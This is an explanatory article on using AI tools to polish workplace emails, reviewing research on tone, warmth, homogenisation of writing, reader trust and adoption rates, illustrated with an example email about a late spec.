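# Using AI to Polish Messages at Work: Tone, Sameness, Trust and Writing Skill

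## What polishing a message with AI means, and how common it is at work

Polishing a message with AI means deciding what to say, writing a draft, and asking a large language model (LLM) to improve the wording. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to write or rewrite text on request. Office workers use LLMs to polish emails, reports and job applications, either by pasting the draft into a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or by pressing a button in their email program. The practice spread after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Researchers have since studied whether it makes messages friendlier, more alike or emptier, what readers conclude about the senders, and whether people who write this way can still write without help.

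The wider field was called AI-mediated communication before ChatGPT existed. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines it as communication between people in which a computer program acts for one of them "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to further that person's goals. Talking to Apple's assistant Siri does not count, because Siri does not stand in for another person. The paper also excludes the ranking of posts in a Facebook feed, because including it would make the term too broad to be of much use to researchers.

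### Degrees of help

Hancock and colleagues sort these tools along several dimensions, two of which matter most for office email. Magnitude is how much the software changes the message, from correcting a spelling to writing a wholly new text. Autonomy is how much the software does without the sender's supervision. Gmail, for example, now offers four degrees of help.

With suggested replies, the sender picks from answers the software has prepared instead of writing one. Early suggestions were short, and a 2018 study cited by Hancock and colleagues found them overly positive ("sounds great!"). Current ones use the context of the conversation and imitate the user's writing style, according to Google's January 2026 announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*.

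Grammar correction changes the sender's draft as little as possible, but the line between correcting and polishing has blurred. Gmail's Proofread tool, for example, checks conciseness, tone and style as well as spelling and grammar, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*.

Polishing also starts from a draft, but here the model may rewrite every sentence. Generating starts from a short instruction, such as "ask Sam for the final spec", and the model supplies the wording and often some of the content. Gmail uses draft length to decide which to offer. When Google (2024) introduced its Polish shortcut, it appeared on drafts of twelve words or more, while an empty draft got a shortcut called Help me write. On a phone the user could then tap Formalize, Elaborate or Shorten. With Elaborate, polishing starts to turn into generating, because the model has to add material to expand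 a twelve-word draft. Polishing can also involve an instruction. Under an update that Google (2026) rolled out in July, a user can ask for a change to an existing draft, such as adding a deadline, and Gmail revises the text.

In an experiment on generated emails, the model generated most of the message's content from a line or two. The experiment's results may not apply when someone uses AI to polish a draft that already contains the facts.

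### Where the recognisable manner comes from

Developers train an LLM in stages. In the first and longest, the model predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and after each guess the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any style, including angry forum posts and contracts. Developers then train it on examples of requests with good answers. In the next stage, called preference training, raters (people or models standing in for them) compare several answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer, and developers adjust the model to make answers of that kind more probable. A rater usually knows nothing about the sender's history with the reader, so a courteous, orderly and inoffensive answer is a safer choice than a curt one that would suit a particular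 pair of colleagues. Over many comparisons, the model develops a default style that is polite, even in tone and rather heavy on thanks.

A user who doesn't want the default style can ask for a blunt rewrite, for example, and will generally get it. Some products also try to match the user's own style. Gmail's Help me write now adapts to the style of emails the user has sent before, according to Android Authority's *Google opens its smartest Gmail writing feature to basically everyone* (2026). But a person who just presses a button marked Polish has given no instruction about style.

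### How many people do it

The large workplace surveys ask about AI in general, or about "writing", so each of their figures measures something wider than polishing.

As of August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily, according to Gallup's running tracker, *Artificial Intelligence*. Use has grown fast. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing earlier Gallup polls, reported that 21% used AI at least occasionally in 2023 and 12% used it daily in autumn 2025. In *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, Nordqvist (2026) reported from a separate national survey that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but that AI's share of all working hours was only 6.3%.

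Writing is narrowly the most common use of AI at work. In Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Gallup's report on the second quarter of 2026, 51% of AI users named writing and editing, and 49% named search or research. Since 52% of workers used AI that quarter, roughly 27% of the workforce writes or edits with it, some of them only a few times a year. Of those who write with AI, 68% said it had improved their productivity, compared with 77% of those who code with it. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, November 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time writing, while most notice no change in mental effort.

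Records of what people type into ChatGPT give a better idea of how much of this is polishing. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic. The sample held about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, and LLMs did the sorting, so that no researcher saw a user's message. Writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages. About two-thirds of writing messages asked ChatGPT to change a text that the user supplied. (National Review gives this as a share of all writing messages, the Harvard summary as a share of those at work.)

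Even the writing category is broader than polishing. David Deming, one of the economists on the study, told The Harvard Gazette (2025) that most of the "writing" consists of jobs such as summarising documents, critiquing op-eds, cutting 1,000 words to 800 or translating into Farsi. Requests to edit or critique a supplied text made up 10.6% of all ChatGPT messages, at work and elsewhere, while writing as a whole made up 28.1%. If such requests make up the same share of writing at work, roughly 15% of work messages ask for something close to polishing. This is a crude estimate, and it covers only the consumer version of ChatGPT, so it leaves out people who press Polish in Gmail.

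According to an internal Google figure reported by Fortune (2026), 70% of business users of "Help me write" in Gmail or Google Docs took the tool's suggestion. The figure doesn't show how often they took it or how much they changed before sending.

Researchers can also measure the practice by looking for traces of it in finished text. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of the text in several kinds of document an LLM had written or substantially changed. They found the mixture of typical human and typical LLM word patterns that best fit a large collection of documents. This method doesn't classify individual documents. The table gives their estimates.

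| Kind of text | Early estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | 1.5% (before ChatGPT) | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 2–3% (before ChatGPT) | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| Company press releases on PRNewswire | 2–3% (before ChatGPT) | about 16% (September 2024) |
| LinkedIn job posts by small firms | 0–2% (before ChatGPT) | 5–10% (October 2023) |
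| United Nations press releases | 3.1% (early 2023) | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) |

The figures from before ChatGPT are false positives, so they show how much the method overestimates. When Liang and colleagues tested it on complaints and press releases with a known share of LLM text, the estimates were 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points too high. The method also misses LLM text that a person has edited heavily and text from models that imitate human writing well. This error is harder to measure, and because of it Liang and colleagues suggest reading their results as a lower bound. The levelling-off they found from late 2023 may therefore mean that people stopped taking up the tools, or that the tools' output became harder to detect.

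Adoption also varied with firm age. Among small employers on LinkedIn, it reached 14.1% at firms founded after 2015 but only 4.0% at firms founded before 1980. For job posts from firms of all sizes, it was 3–4%.

Today's shares are probably higher, given how much workplace use of AI has grown since the data end. But these estimates are weak evidence about emails between colleagues, because press releases and complaints are formal texts that people write for strangers, and the estimates count polished and generated text together.

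### One email in three versions

Suppose a project lead is waiting for a spec, the document that sets out what the team has to build for a customer called Acme. The lead writes to the colleague responsible:

> Sam, the spec came late again and we lost three days. I need the final version by Tuesday noon or we miss the Acme date.

On rereading, this looks harsh, so the lead asks an LLM to make it friendlier. The result might be what can be called the complete version:

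> Hi Sam, thanks for your work on the spec. It came late again, and that delayed us by three days. Could you send me the final version by Tuesday noon? Any later and we will miss the Acme date.

Every fact in the draft is still there, including the awkward word "again". The demand has become a request, and there is a line of thanks that the lead did not write and may not entirely mean. The same instruction could also produce a vague version:

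> Hi Sam, I hope your week is going well! Thank you for all the effort you have put into the spec. I wanted to check in and see how the final version is coming along. Timely handoffs make a real difference to the whole team, so I'd love to see it whenever you have a chance. Thanks so much for your help!

This version is more than twice as long as the draft, yet it omits the delay, the deadline and the customer. "Whenever you have a chance" is worse than an omission because it implies that Sam can miss Tuesday.

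Both rewrites have a warmer tone than the draft, but Sam may not see the lead as a warmer person as a result. In this case, the friendlier tone did not require leaving anything out, since the complete version is polite and still includes the deadline.

Sameness shows only across several emails. Ten project leads, some terse, some chatty and one who likes to joke, might all use AI to polish their complaints to Sam. If all ten emails open by hoping that Sam's week is going well, Sam can no longer tell the senders apart by how they write, even though each email may be better than its draft.

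Sam also reads an email for what it reveals about the sender. The blunt draft showed that the lead was annoyed and had not spent long on the wording. The vague version hides the annoyance, and its careful wording is poor evidence of care if an AI tool wrote it. Sam may suspect this and think less of the lead.

The question of skill concerns only the lead. Turning the blunt draft into the complete version takes judgement about what to soften and what to leave as it is. A lead who relies on an LLM for this every working day for a year might lose that judgement, or might learn it from reading so many good rewrites. To find out, someone would have to look at what the lead writes without the tool.

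## Whether polished messages are friendlier

"Friendlier" can mean several things, and researchers who seem to disagree have often measured different ones. A warm tone is wording that expresses goodwill or concern, such as "I hope your week is going well". Politeness is the use of conventional phrases that soften a demand, such as "please" and "could you". Formality is how far the wording is from casual speech. Warmth is the reader's impression that the sender is kind and well-meaning. That impression depends on more than the text, because readers usually already know something about the sender.

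The request to Sam for the late spec shows that politeness, formality and warmth don't always occur together. "Please send the final version by Tuesday noon" is polite without being warm. "I should be grateful to receive the final version by noon on Tuesday" is more formal and, if anything, colder. "You're a star, now get me that spec by Tuesday or we're both toast" is warm but neither formal nor especially polite.

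The vague AI rewrite, which left out the delay and the deadline, had the warmest tone of the three versions. But Sam knows the spec was late, and may find the good wishes evasive and conclude that the lead avoids awkward subjects. And the blunt draft may not offend Sam if the lead spent last weekend helping with the spec.

### Google's suggested replies

Some of the earliest experimental evidence on tone and warmth concerns a much simpler tool, the short suggested replies that made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail in 2017. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with Google's suggestions.

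In one experiment, 219 pairs of crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) discussed a policy issue in a chat app for about seven minutes. The researchers randomly chose, separately for each person, whether the app offered suggested replies. Afterwards, participants rated their partner's affiliation, which is close to warmth, by judging how well adjectives such as "kindhearted" described the partner. To measure cooperation, they rated statements about the conversation, such as "we often criticize each other". They also guessed how often their partner had used suggested replies.

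The more a participant suspected the partner of using AI to reply, the lower the ratings of affiliation and cooperation, even after the researchers allowed for the partner's actual use. These guesses were only weakly related to actual use, with a correlation of 0.22 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Suspicion may not have caused the lower ratings, since someone who already found a partner cold or distracted might have guessed that a machine was writing the replies. Experiments in which researchers tell readers about AI use are better evidence on that point.

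The effect of actual use is harder to measure because people chose whether to tap the suggestions. If friendly people tap them more often, comparing heavy and light users will make the suggestions look more effective than they are. To deal with this, Hohenstein and colleagues used the random draw that gave some people access as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes how much people use the tool but is unrelated to what they are like.

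The calculation first compares the ratings of partners with access, whether or not they used it, with the ratings of partners without it. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference in ratings beyond random noise must come from access. The calculation then divides this difference by the difference in use between the groups to get the effect of use. This works only if access affects the ratings solely through use. That is plausible here, because the raters didn't know who had access, and seeing the suggestions had no detectable effect on the tone of what people typed themselves.

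By this method, a partner's use of suggested replies raised ratings of affiliation and cooperation but had no detectable effect on how dominant the partner seemed. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the estimates compare using no suggested replies with using only suggested replies, whereas suggestions made up just 14.3% of messages on average. Speed may explain part of the gain, since people with access to suggestions sent 10.2% more messages per minute.

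Participants also wrote more positively when their partners used more suggestions, even in the messages they typed by hand. So people may return a friendly tone as well as notice it.

The other experiment tested more directly whether the suggestions changed the tone. Hohenstein and colleagues assigned 291 pairs to one of four conditions: Google's suggestions, suggestions that crowdworkers had rated positive, suggestions they had rated negative, or no suggestions. A program scored each conversation's emotional content from its words. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's did, but Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than having none. When the researchers removed the suggested replies from the transcripts, the conditions hardly differed.

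It is therefore unclear why partners who used suggestions got better ratings in the 219-pair experiment. Participants with access to suggestions wrote slightly more positively, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out the suggested replies themselves. A warmer tone, quicker answers or both may have contributed.

### Rewriting difficult emails

Current tools can rewrite a whole email, so they have far more room to change its tone. Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, studied this with a game in which players work in the personnel department of a fictional company. The game has five scenarios:

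- refusing a new engineer a private office without dampening his enthusiasm
- reconciling two colleagues whose advertising project is failing
- telling a remote worker with a newborn son to come back to the office
- finding out why a veteran engineer is unhappy
- offering to rehire an investor's son if he admits what went wrong

The researchers collected more than 600 emails, some written by people, some by LLMs, and some written by people and then rewritten by LLMs. Another LLM, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored every paragraph from 1 to 7 for empathy and formality. Empathy meant acknowledging the recipient's perspective and trying to help, so it measured warmth of tone. Formality ranged from casual or blunt to polished and corporate.

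The LLMs' own emails mostly scored high on both empathy and formality, while people's emails varied much more. When an LLM rewrote a person's email, it moved the email towards the LLMs' style, and the drafts furthest from that style changed most. For example, one player told the remote worker that the company was "very rigid" and would make no exceptions for childcare. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, opened its rewrite with congratulations on the baby. The rewrite scored 5.0 points higher on empathy and 1.8 points higher on formality.

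The opposite change was harder to get. Nguyen and colleagues asked a fairly small model, Qwen 3 30B, to rewrite LLM emails so that they would score 1 on both scales. It failed until they gave it examples of curt emails written by people. A user who wants a blunt rewrite may therefore need to include examples, at least with a model of that size.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the recipient and judge whether each email achieved its goal. Emails written by people succeeded 23.5% of the time. The best models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, succeeded 54% and 48% of the time, while weaker ones did about as well as people. Human drafts rewritten by an LLM usually did better than the original drafts, and sometimes better than emails an LLM wrote alone. In the private-office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each succeeded 40% of the time with their own emails and nearly always when they rewrote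 a human one. The advantage was weakest in the rehiring scenario.

An LLM judge may prefer the way LLMs write, possibly because the models wrote longer emails than people did. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by telling the models to write to lengths drawn at random from the human emails. Kimi K2 then passed 30% of the time and Qwen 3 14%, against 6% for people. (These three figures are comparable only with one another, because the human rate here is well below the 23.5% in the main results.) Length explains part of the models' advantage, but apparently not all of it.

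Controlling for length does not rule out that the LLM judge preferred the way LLMs write. The strongest LLM writers still beat people overall when the researchers repeated the comparison with three other judges, but those judges were also LLMs. No human recipient judged whether an email was persuasive or whether its sender seemed kind. Human checks on the tone scores were also limited. Two people and one LLM all scored the same four emails, with moderate agreement.

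The human emails were also a weak standard of comparison. Players had no real colleague to offend, and some grew annoyed after failing repeatedly. One answered the request for an office with "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem". An LLM improves this email by making it professional, but few people would have sent the original at work. The 23.5% therefore probably understates how well office workers handle such emails, and rewriting probably helps less with a draft that someone wrote in earnest.

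Some of the judges' explanations also give reasons not to add as much warmth as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked down one refusal of the private office partly because enthusiasm might seem inauthentic alongside disappointing news. GPT-5.2 marked down an email to the remote worker for a similar reason, while GPT-4o and other weaker judges favoured the same emails. For the rehiring scenario, the researchers' scoring guide treats a very soft or empathetic tone as tactless because it makes a serious mistake look minor.

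### Customer support

Unlike the game, customer support involves real readers who want something from the exchange. The tools there suggest replies that an employee can send, edit or ignore, so they are closer to generating messages than to polishing them.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents for a large American software company. The company introduced an AI tool in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. They used a language model to score the sentiment of customers' and agents' messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). After agents got the tool, their customers' sentiment rose by 0.18 points, a large change equal to half a standard deviation. Requests for a manager, which customers had made in about 6% of chats, fell by almost a quarter.

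Customers became friendlier even though the agents' own sentiment hardly changed. It rose by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant, and was already very high, as one would expect in customer service. Customers were probably friendlier partly because they got better help, since agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. Clearer English probably contributed too. Four-fifths of the agents worked in the Philippines, and the tool made their messages easier to understand and more like those of American native speakers.

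Still, a sentiment score can miss changes in tone. "I'm sorry, that's the second time your order has gone missing" is empathetic but not positive. The company had designed the suggestions to favour empathetic replies, and the agents may have become more sympathetic without becoming more cheerful.

*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas that did measure empathy. The experiment covered 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations over a year. With AI suggestions, agents answered 22% faster, and LLMs rated their messages higher for empathy, information and solutions, with the largest gain in empathy. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription became noticeably more positive. Customers with repeat complaints barely did, because their problems came from faults such as recurring delivery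 failures, which a sympathetic message couldn't fix.

Customers who had just dealt with an unhelpful chatbot sometimes mistook a very quick human reply for another bot's, and slower replies improved their mood.

A larger trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba measured customers' opinion of the service separately from whether their problems went away. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 fairly new agents in early 2024, about half of whom were randomly given an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Access to the assistant raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Agents used the suggestions in only a minority of chats, so the researchers also used the instrumental-variable method to estimate the effect of use itself. They estimated that going from no use to use in every chat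 would raise ratings by 0.184 points.

But customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. The assistant gave agents no new powers to grant refunds or make exceptions, so it could improve the conversation without changing what the customer got. The trial did not isolate tone, and faster diagnosis may have pleased customers as much as better wording did.

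The effect also varied widely between agents. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest previous ratings, and lowered them by 0.28 points for the fifth with the highest. Ni and colleagues found that when the top agents used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly. Their lower ratings may therefore have had little to do with how their messages sounded.

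These results apply only partly to colleagues. They suggest that wording cannot make up for an unsolved problem, which applies equally to a project lead who writes kindly about a deadline Sam cannot meet. But a customer usually deals with an agent briefly and knows nothing about them. Sam has known the lead for longer and can compare a sudden rise in friendliness with how the lead normally writes and behaves.

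### Who gets the formal version

The tone of AI-written messages can also depend on how the user words the request. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether LLMs respond differently to language that women use more often than men, including hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective words ("we", "our") and expressive adjectives ("lovely").

Researchers took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two ways, one with more language features associated with women and one with fewer, while keeping the task the same. When given both versions, four models generally produced plainer text with shorter words for the one with more of these features.

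GPT-4's replies to the woman-associated requests were also less formal. They scored 60.2 on a formality measure based on the balance of noun-like and verb-like words, compared with 63.1 for replies to the man-associated requests. But politeness markers were about equally common in both sets of replies, even though they were at least seven times as common in the woman-associated requests as in the man-associated ones. This is a good reason to measure formality and politeness separately.

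Van Koevering and Field tested whether the models were simply copying the style of the request. The formality of a request explained only 3.7% of the variation in the formality of the emails. Across all their measures of complexity and style, the style of the request never explained more than about a third of the variation. Adding a typically male or female name for the sign-off had virtually no effect, so the models were responding to the request's phrasing rather than a stated identity, and a man who hedges would also get the plainer version.

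There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The emails differed by three points, far less than the 15-point difference between the requests. Human raters also found the woman-associated requests less realistic than the others (3.35 against 4.33 on a five-point scale). In the published example, the reply to the woman-associated request begins with chat ("I'd be happy to help") before the email starts. If the scores included such openings, part of the difference comes from text that a user wouldn't send.

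It is also unknown whether colleagues would notice. Field told Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, that sending such text to a colleague "is going to reflect on you". But the researchers tested this only with GPT-4 as the reader, on 105 pairs of job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rated the writer of the man-associated version as seeming more competent in 25 pairs and the writer of the woman-associated version in 11, and called 67 pairs a tie. Most of the requests were for new messages, so the effect on polishing a finished draft could be larger or smaller.

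### Whether added warmth keeps its value

The best argument for a warmer tone is that it helps senders whose own drafts would have caused needless offence. Someone writing in a hurry or in a second language may sound harsher than they mean to, and the reader can't hear their voice or see their face to correct the impression. Some people also face more criticism than others for being direct. Axios' *Women have always self-edited. Now they're using ChatGPT to do it* (2025) describes women who already put effort into adjusting their tone and now use AI for it. One runs her emails through AI because she doesn't want to seem "too pushy". If the tool saves her ten minutes of worry over each email, she benefits even if no reader notices a difference.

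The same article shows that AI doesn't always soften a message. Susannah Shattuck, head of product at Credo AI, asks Claude to revise her counteroffers to vendors and finds that it nearly always pushes her to be tougher. Another woman writes her own messages and then asks ChatGPT how a reader might take them, so she is warned about tone but still chooses the words herself.

The case against is that warmth stops meaning anything once every message has it. Suppose everyone at Sam's company presses Polish before sending. A lead who loves the spec and a lead who is furious about it will both thank Sam for the hard work, so Sam can't tell from the thanks which of them is pleased. Sam also loses the signs of hostility that a blunt draft would have contained. And once most emails open with good wishes, "Please send the spec by Tuesday" from someone who doesn't use the tool may seem cold, although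 nobody would have minded it before.

This argument is strong for thanks, praise and expressions of concern, because they are meant to tell the reader how the sender feels. It is much weaker for ordinary politeness. "Dear Ms Li" prevents a slight even though nobody reads it as a sign of affection, and "Could you send it by Tuesday?" lets Sam reply that Tuesday is impossible, however many other people use the same phrase.

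None of these experiments shows whether added warmth loses its effect over time. Hohenstein and colleagues' pairs talked for a few minutes and never met again. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the improvement in customers' tone lasted, but, unlike Sam with the lead, a customer doesn't hear from the same agent every day. To test the argument, researchers would have to follow the same colleagues for months as more of them started using the tool.

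For now, polishing seems most likely to help when the draft is harsher than the sender intends. A draft that is already courteous gains little from another line of good wishes, and each such line makes readers a bit more likely to skip the next one. The lead could ask the AI tool only to remove anything that sounds like an accusation, without adding thanks. If the lead is grateful, mentioning the Saturday that Sam spent redoing the interface section would still mean something, because the tool could not have got that detail from the draft.

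## Whether polished messages become more alike

Homogenisation means that the differences between people's texts shrink. To detect it, researchers have to compare how widely a group's texts vary with and without AI, because one draft and its rewrite show only how that text changed. When ten people polish their emails with the same tool, all ten emails may change and still differ from one another as much as the drafts did.

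Suppose three people's drafts score 4, 8 and 12 on some scale of complexity. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. Here the mean is 8 and the squared distances are 16, 0 and 16, so the variance is 32 ÷ 3, or about 10.7. Polishing could raise the mean to 10 in two quite different ways:

| | Scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 4, 8, 12 | 8 | 10.7 |
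| Polishing changes the style only | 6, 10, 14 | 10 | 10.7 |
| Polishing homogenises | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.7 |

With scores of 6, 10 and 14, the writers are as easy to tell apart as before. With 9, 10 and 11, neighbouring writers are only a point apart, and one person's emails probably vary by more than that from day to day. Real edits can both shift the scores and bring them closer together. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found edits that shift essays in one direction, which doesn't by itself make the essays more alike.

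There is some reason to expect office emails to become more alike. When Nguyen and colleagues had LLMs rewrite emails from their personnel game, the drafts furthest from the LLMs' own style changed most. The last row of the table shows the same pattern, with the writer who scored 4 moving five points and the writer who scored 12 moving one.

### Words, style and ideas

Texts can share words, style or ideas, and one kind of sameness doesn't guarantee another. Ten emails that open with "I hope this finds you well" share words. Ten emails made of polite, balanced, medium-length sentences share a style, even if no phrase occurs twice. Ten managers who all propose a weekly check-in to fix late specs share an idea, even if they word it differently.

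Researchers can easily count the words that texts share. To compare style, they usually score each text on features such as sentence structure and look at the spread of the scores. To compare ideas, many use sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two embeddings. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the two lists' lengths multiplied together (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

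These similarity scores are hard to interpret because two texts can score as similar without sharing an idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that LLM answers to unrelated requests had a typical similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differed, as when one compared time to a river and another to a thief. So two emails about a late spec may score 0.7 only because they share a topic. A better test compares AI-assisted texts with texts people wrote unaided for the same task.

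### Rewriting existing drafts

The most direct test of polishing comes from Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which Nature Human Behaviour published in August 2026. They had three LLMs rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all written before ChatGPT was released. Most of the instructions were fairly neutral, such as to rephrase a text, correct its grammar, or polish it without changing its meaning. The researchers scored each text's complexity by combining five features, including vocabulary variety and the distance between grammatically linked words.

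Rewriting usually made the texts more alike, cutting the variance of these scores by 21 to 50%, according to the paper's summary. The detailed results for the two instructions that the paper reports most fully are a little less uniform. Variance fell by 16 to 50% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and kind of text, though the smallest fall was not statistically significant. It rose by 23% in the twelfth, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

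The figure of 21 to 50% comes from 2,000 of the paper's more than 880,000 texts. Most of the rest are Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts, used to study trends since 2018. Variance in complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT came out. The share of apparently AI-written texts also helped to predict later falls in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles, perhaps because editors already enforce a house style.

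The trends are weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment. Abstracts were becoming more alike before ChatGPT. On Reddit, the best-fitting delay between AI use and its effect was 20 months, which is long for a tool people can start using in a day. Sourati and colleagues suggest that Reddit's users took up AI gradually.

The rewrites largely kept the meaning of the originals. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a similarity above 0.95. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs for similarity of content, and the average was 2.97 out of 3. Neither check would reliably catch a single missing detail, such as a deadline.

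Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting a text hides its author's traits. They trained programs to predict these traits from original texts, then ran them on rewritten ones. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average. For the gender of members of Congress, predicted from their speeches, it fell from 0.69 to 0.62, where random guessing would score about 0.50. For their age group, it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 of random guessing. The programs also more often misclassified authors as older people, men and Democrats.

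Some of this loss may come from a change in style rather than from homogenisation. The programs were trained only on original texts, so a rewrite that moved everyone's style in the same direction could cause them to make errors even if the writers' styles remained distinct. A program trained on polished texts might do better.

The paper also reports that several known links between word use and personality disappeared after rewriting, but some of these correlations barely changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant. The stronger link between neuroticism and negative words remained intact.

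The models (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B) came out between 2022 and 2024, before Gmail's writing tool began to imitate each user's style, so the exact percentages may not hold for current tools. Abstracts also follow stricter conventions than office email, which ranges from fragments to full paragraphs and so has more variety to lose.

### More varied words, less varied ideas

University applications provide evidence on a much larger scale, from writers with a strong reason to stand out. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues studied personal statements from 372,793 applicants, comparing those written before ChatGPT's release with those written after. The vocabulary became more varied, but the ideas became less varied. Sentences within each essay grew closer in meaning, as did essays by different applicants.

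In human writing, varied words and varied ideas tend to go together. Moon and colleagues found that this link was weaker or even reversed in LLM writing. An LLM can easily use a synonym to avoid repeating a word without making a new point.

A comparison of essays before and after 2022 can't isolate the effect of AI. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions, which gave some applicants a new reason to write about their background, and the trends were strongest among applicants from minority groups. But Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments in which AI use caused the same combination of varied words and similar ideas, so AI is probably at least part of the explanation.

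Raters didn't notice the loss. They judged the essays written after ChatGPT to be more creative, apparently because of the richer vocabulary, even when they considered many essays together. A manager who reads ten polished proposals might therefore find each one fresh and not notice that they all recommend the same thing.

The split between words and ideas also helps explain the main contrary finding. Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, compared about 33,000 online news articles from 2018 with 29,000 from 2024. Words that LLMs favour, such as "delve", rose from 0.23% to 0.35% of the words counted, but vocabulary did not become less diverse. Two measures of diversity hardly changed, and a third showed an increase.

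All three measures compare the number of different words in a text with its total number of words. They show how varied the vocabulary is within each article, but don't directly measure differences between articles. A newspaper could print the same article a thousand times and still score very well if that article had a varied vocabulary. Fitterer and colleagues doubt that the measures can detect homogenisation in such a large collection. They also expected professional newsrooms to publish little LLM text. Their result is good evidence against the claim that AI has impoverished the vocabulary of news, but it is barely relevant to whether different people's texts have become more alike.

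PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) which found that different users' ideas, designs and creative texts tended to be more alike when produced with AI. Most office messages are less open-ended than a story or a design, so their ideas have less room to converge.

### Indian writers and American suggestions

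Convergence can also erase differences between groups, so it matters whose style becomes the common one. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Participants wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, a randomly selected group saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

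The Indian participants wrote more like the Americans when they had AI suggestions. Some of the change was in content, since the model often suggested pizza as the favourite food and Christmas as the favourite festival. Their style changed too, and they sometimes described their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might.

AI supplied 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'. Both groups finished about a third faster than people without suggestions. But the Indian participants gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, and they had to modify suggestions in slightly more of their tasks, so they had to rely on the tool more to get a similar benefit.

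For the leave email, the most common suggestions were stock phrases such as "finds you well", which aren't obviously tied to any country. At work, such a tool may lead people to use office clichés more than American customs. The experiment tested suggestions that appear while someone is still deciding what to write. Polishing happens after the writer has chosen the content, so it is less likely to replace an Indian festival with Christmas, though it could still change how the writer describes the festival.

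### Prepared remarks and live answers

Direct evidence on business language comes from earnings calls, in which a public company's executives present the quarter's results to investors. Staff can polish the prepared presentation beforehand, but not the live answers to investors' questions. Ammann (2026) reports in *Will AI make corporate communication sound the same?* that Jujun Huang of Binghamton University and colleagues compared the two parts in a large sample of transcripts. They found strong similarities between different companies' presentations, while the live answers remained distinct.

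The comparison is useful because the prepared remarks and live answers come from the same company on the same day, so differences in business conditions can't easily explain the contrast. Its weakness is that lawyers and press officers made prepared remarks sound alike long before ChatGPT, and live answers vary partly because the questions do. The best evidence for an effect of AI would be a gap between the two that widened as companies adopted the tools.

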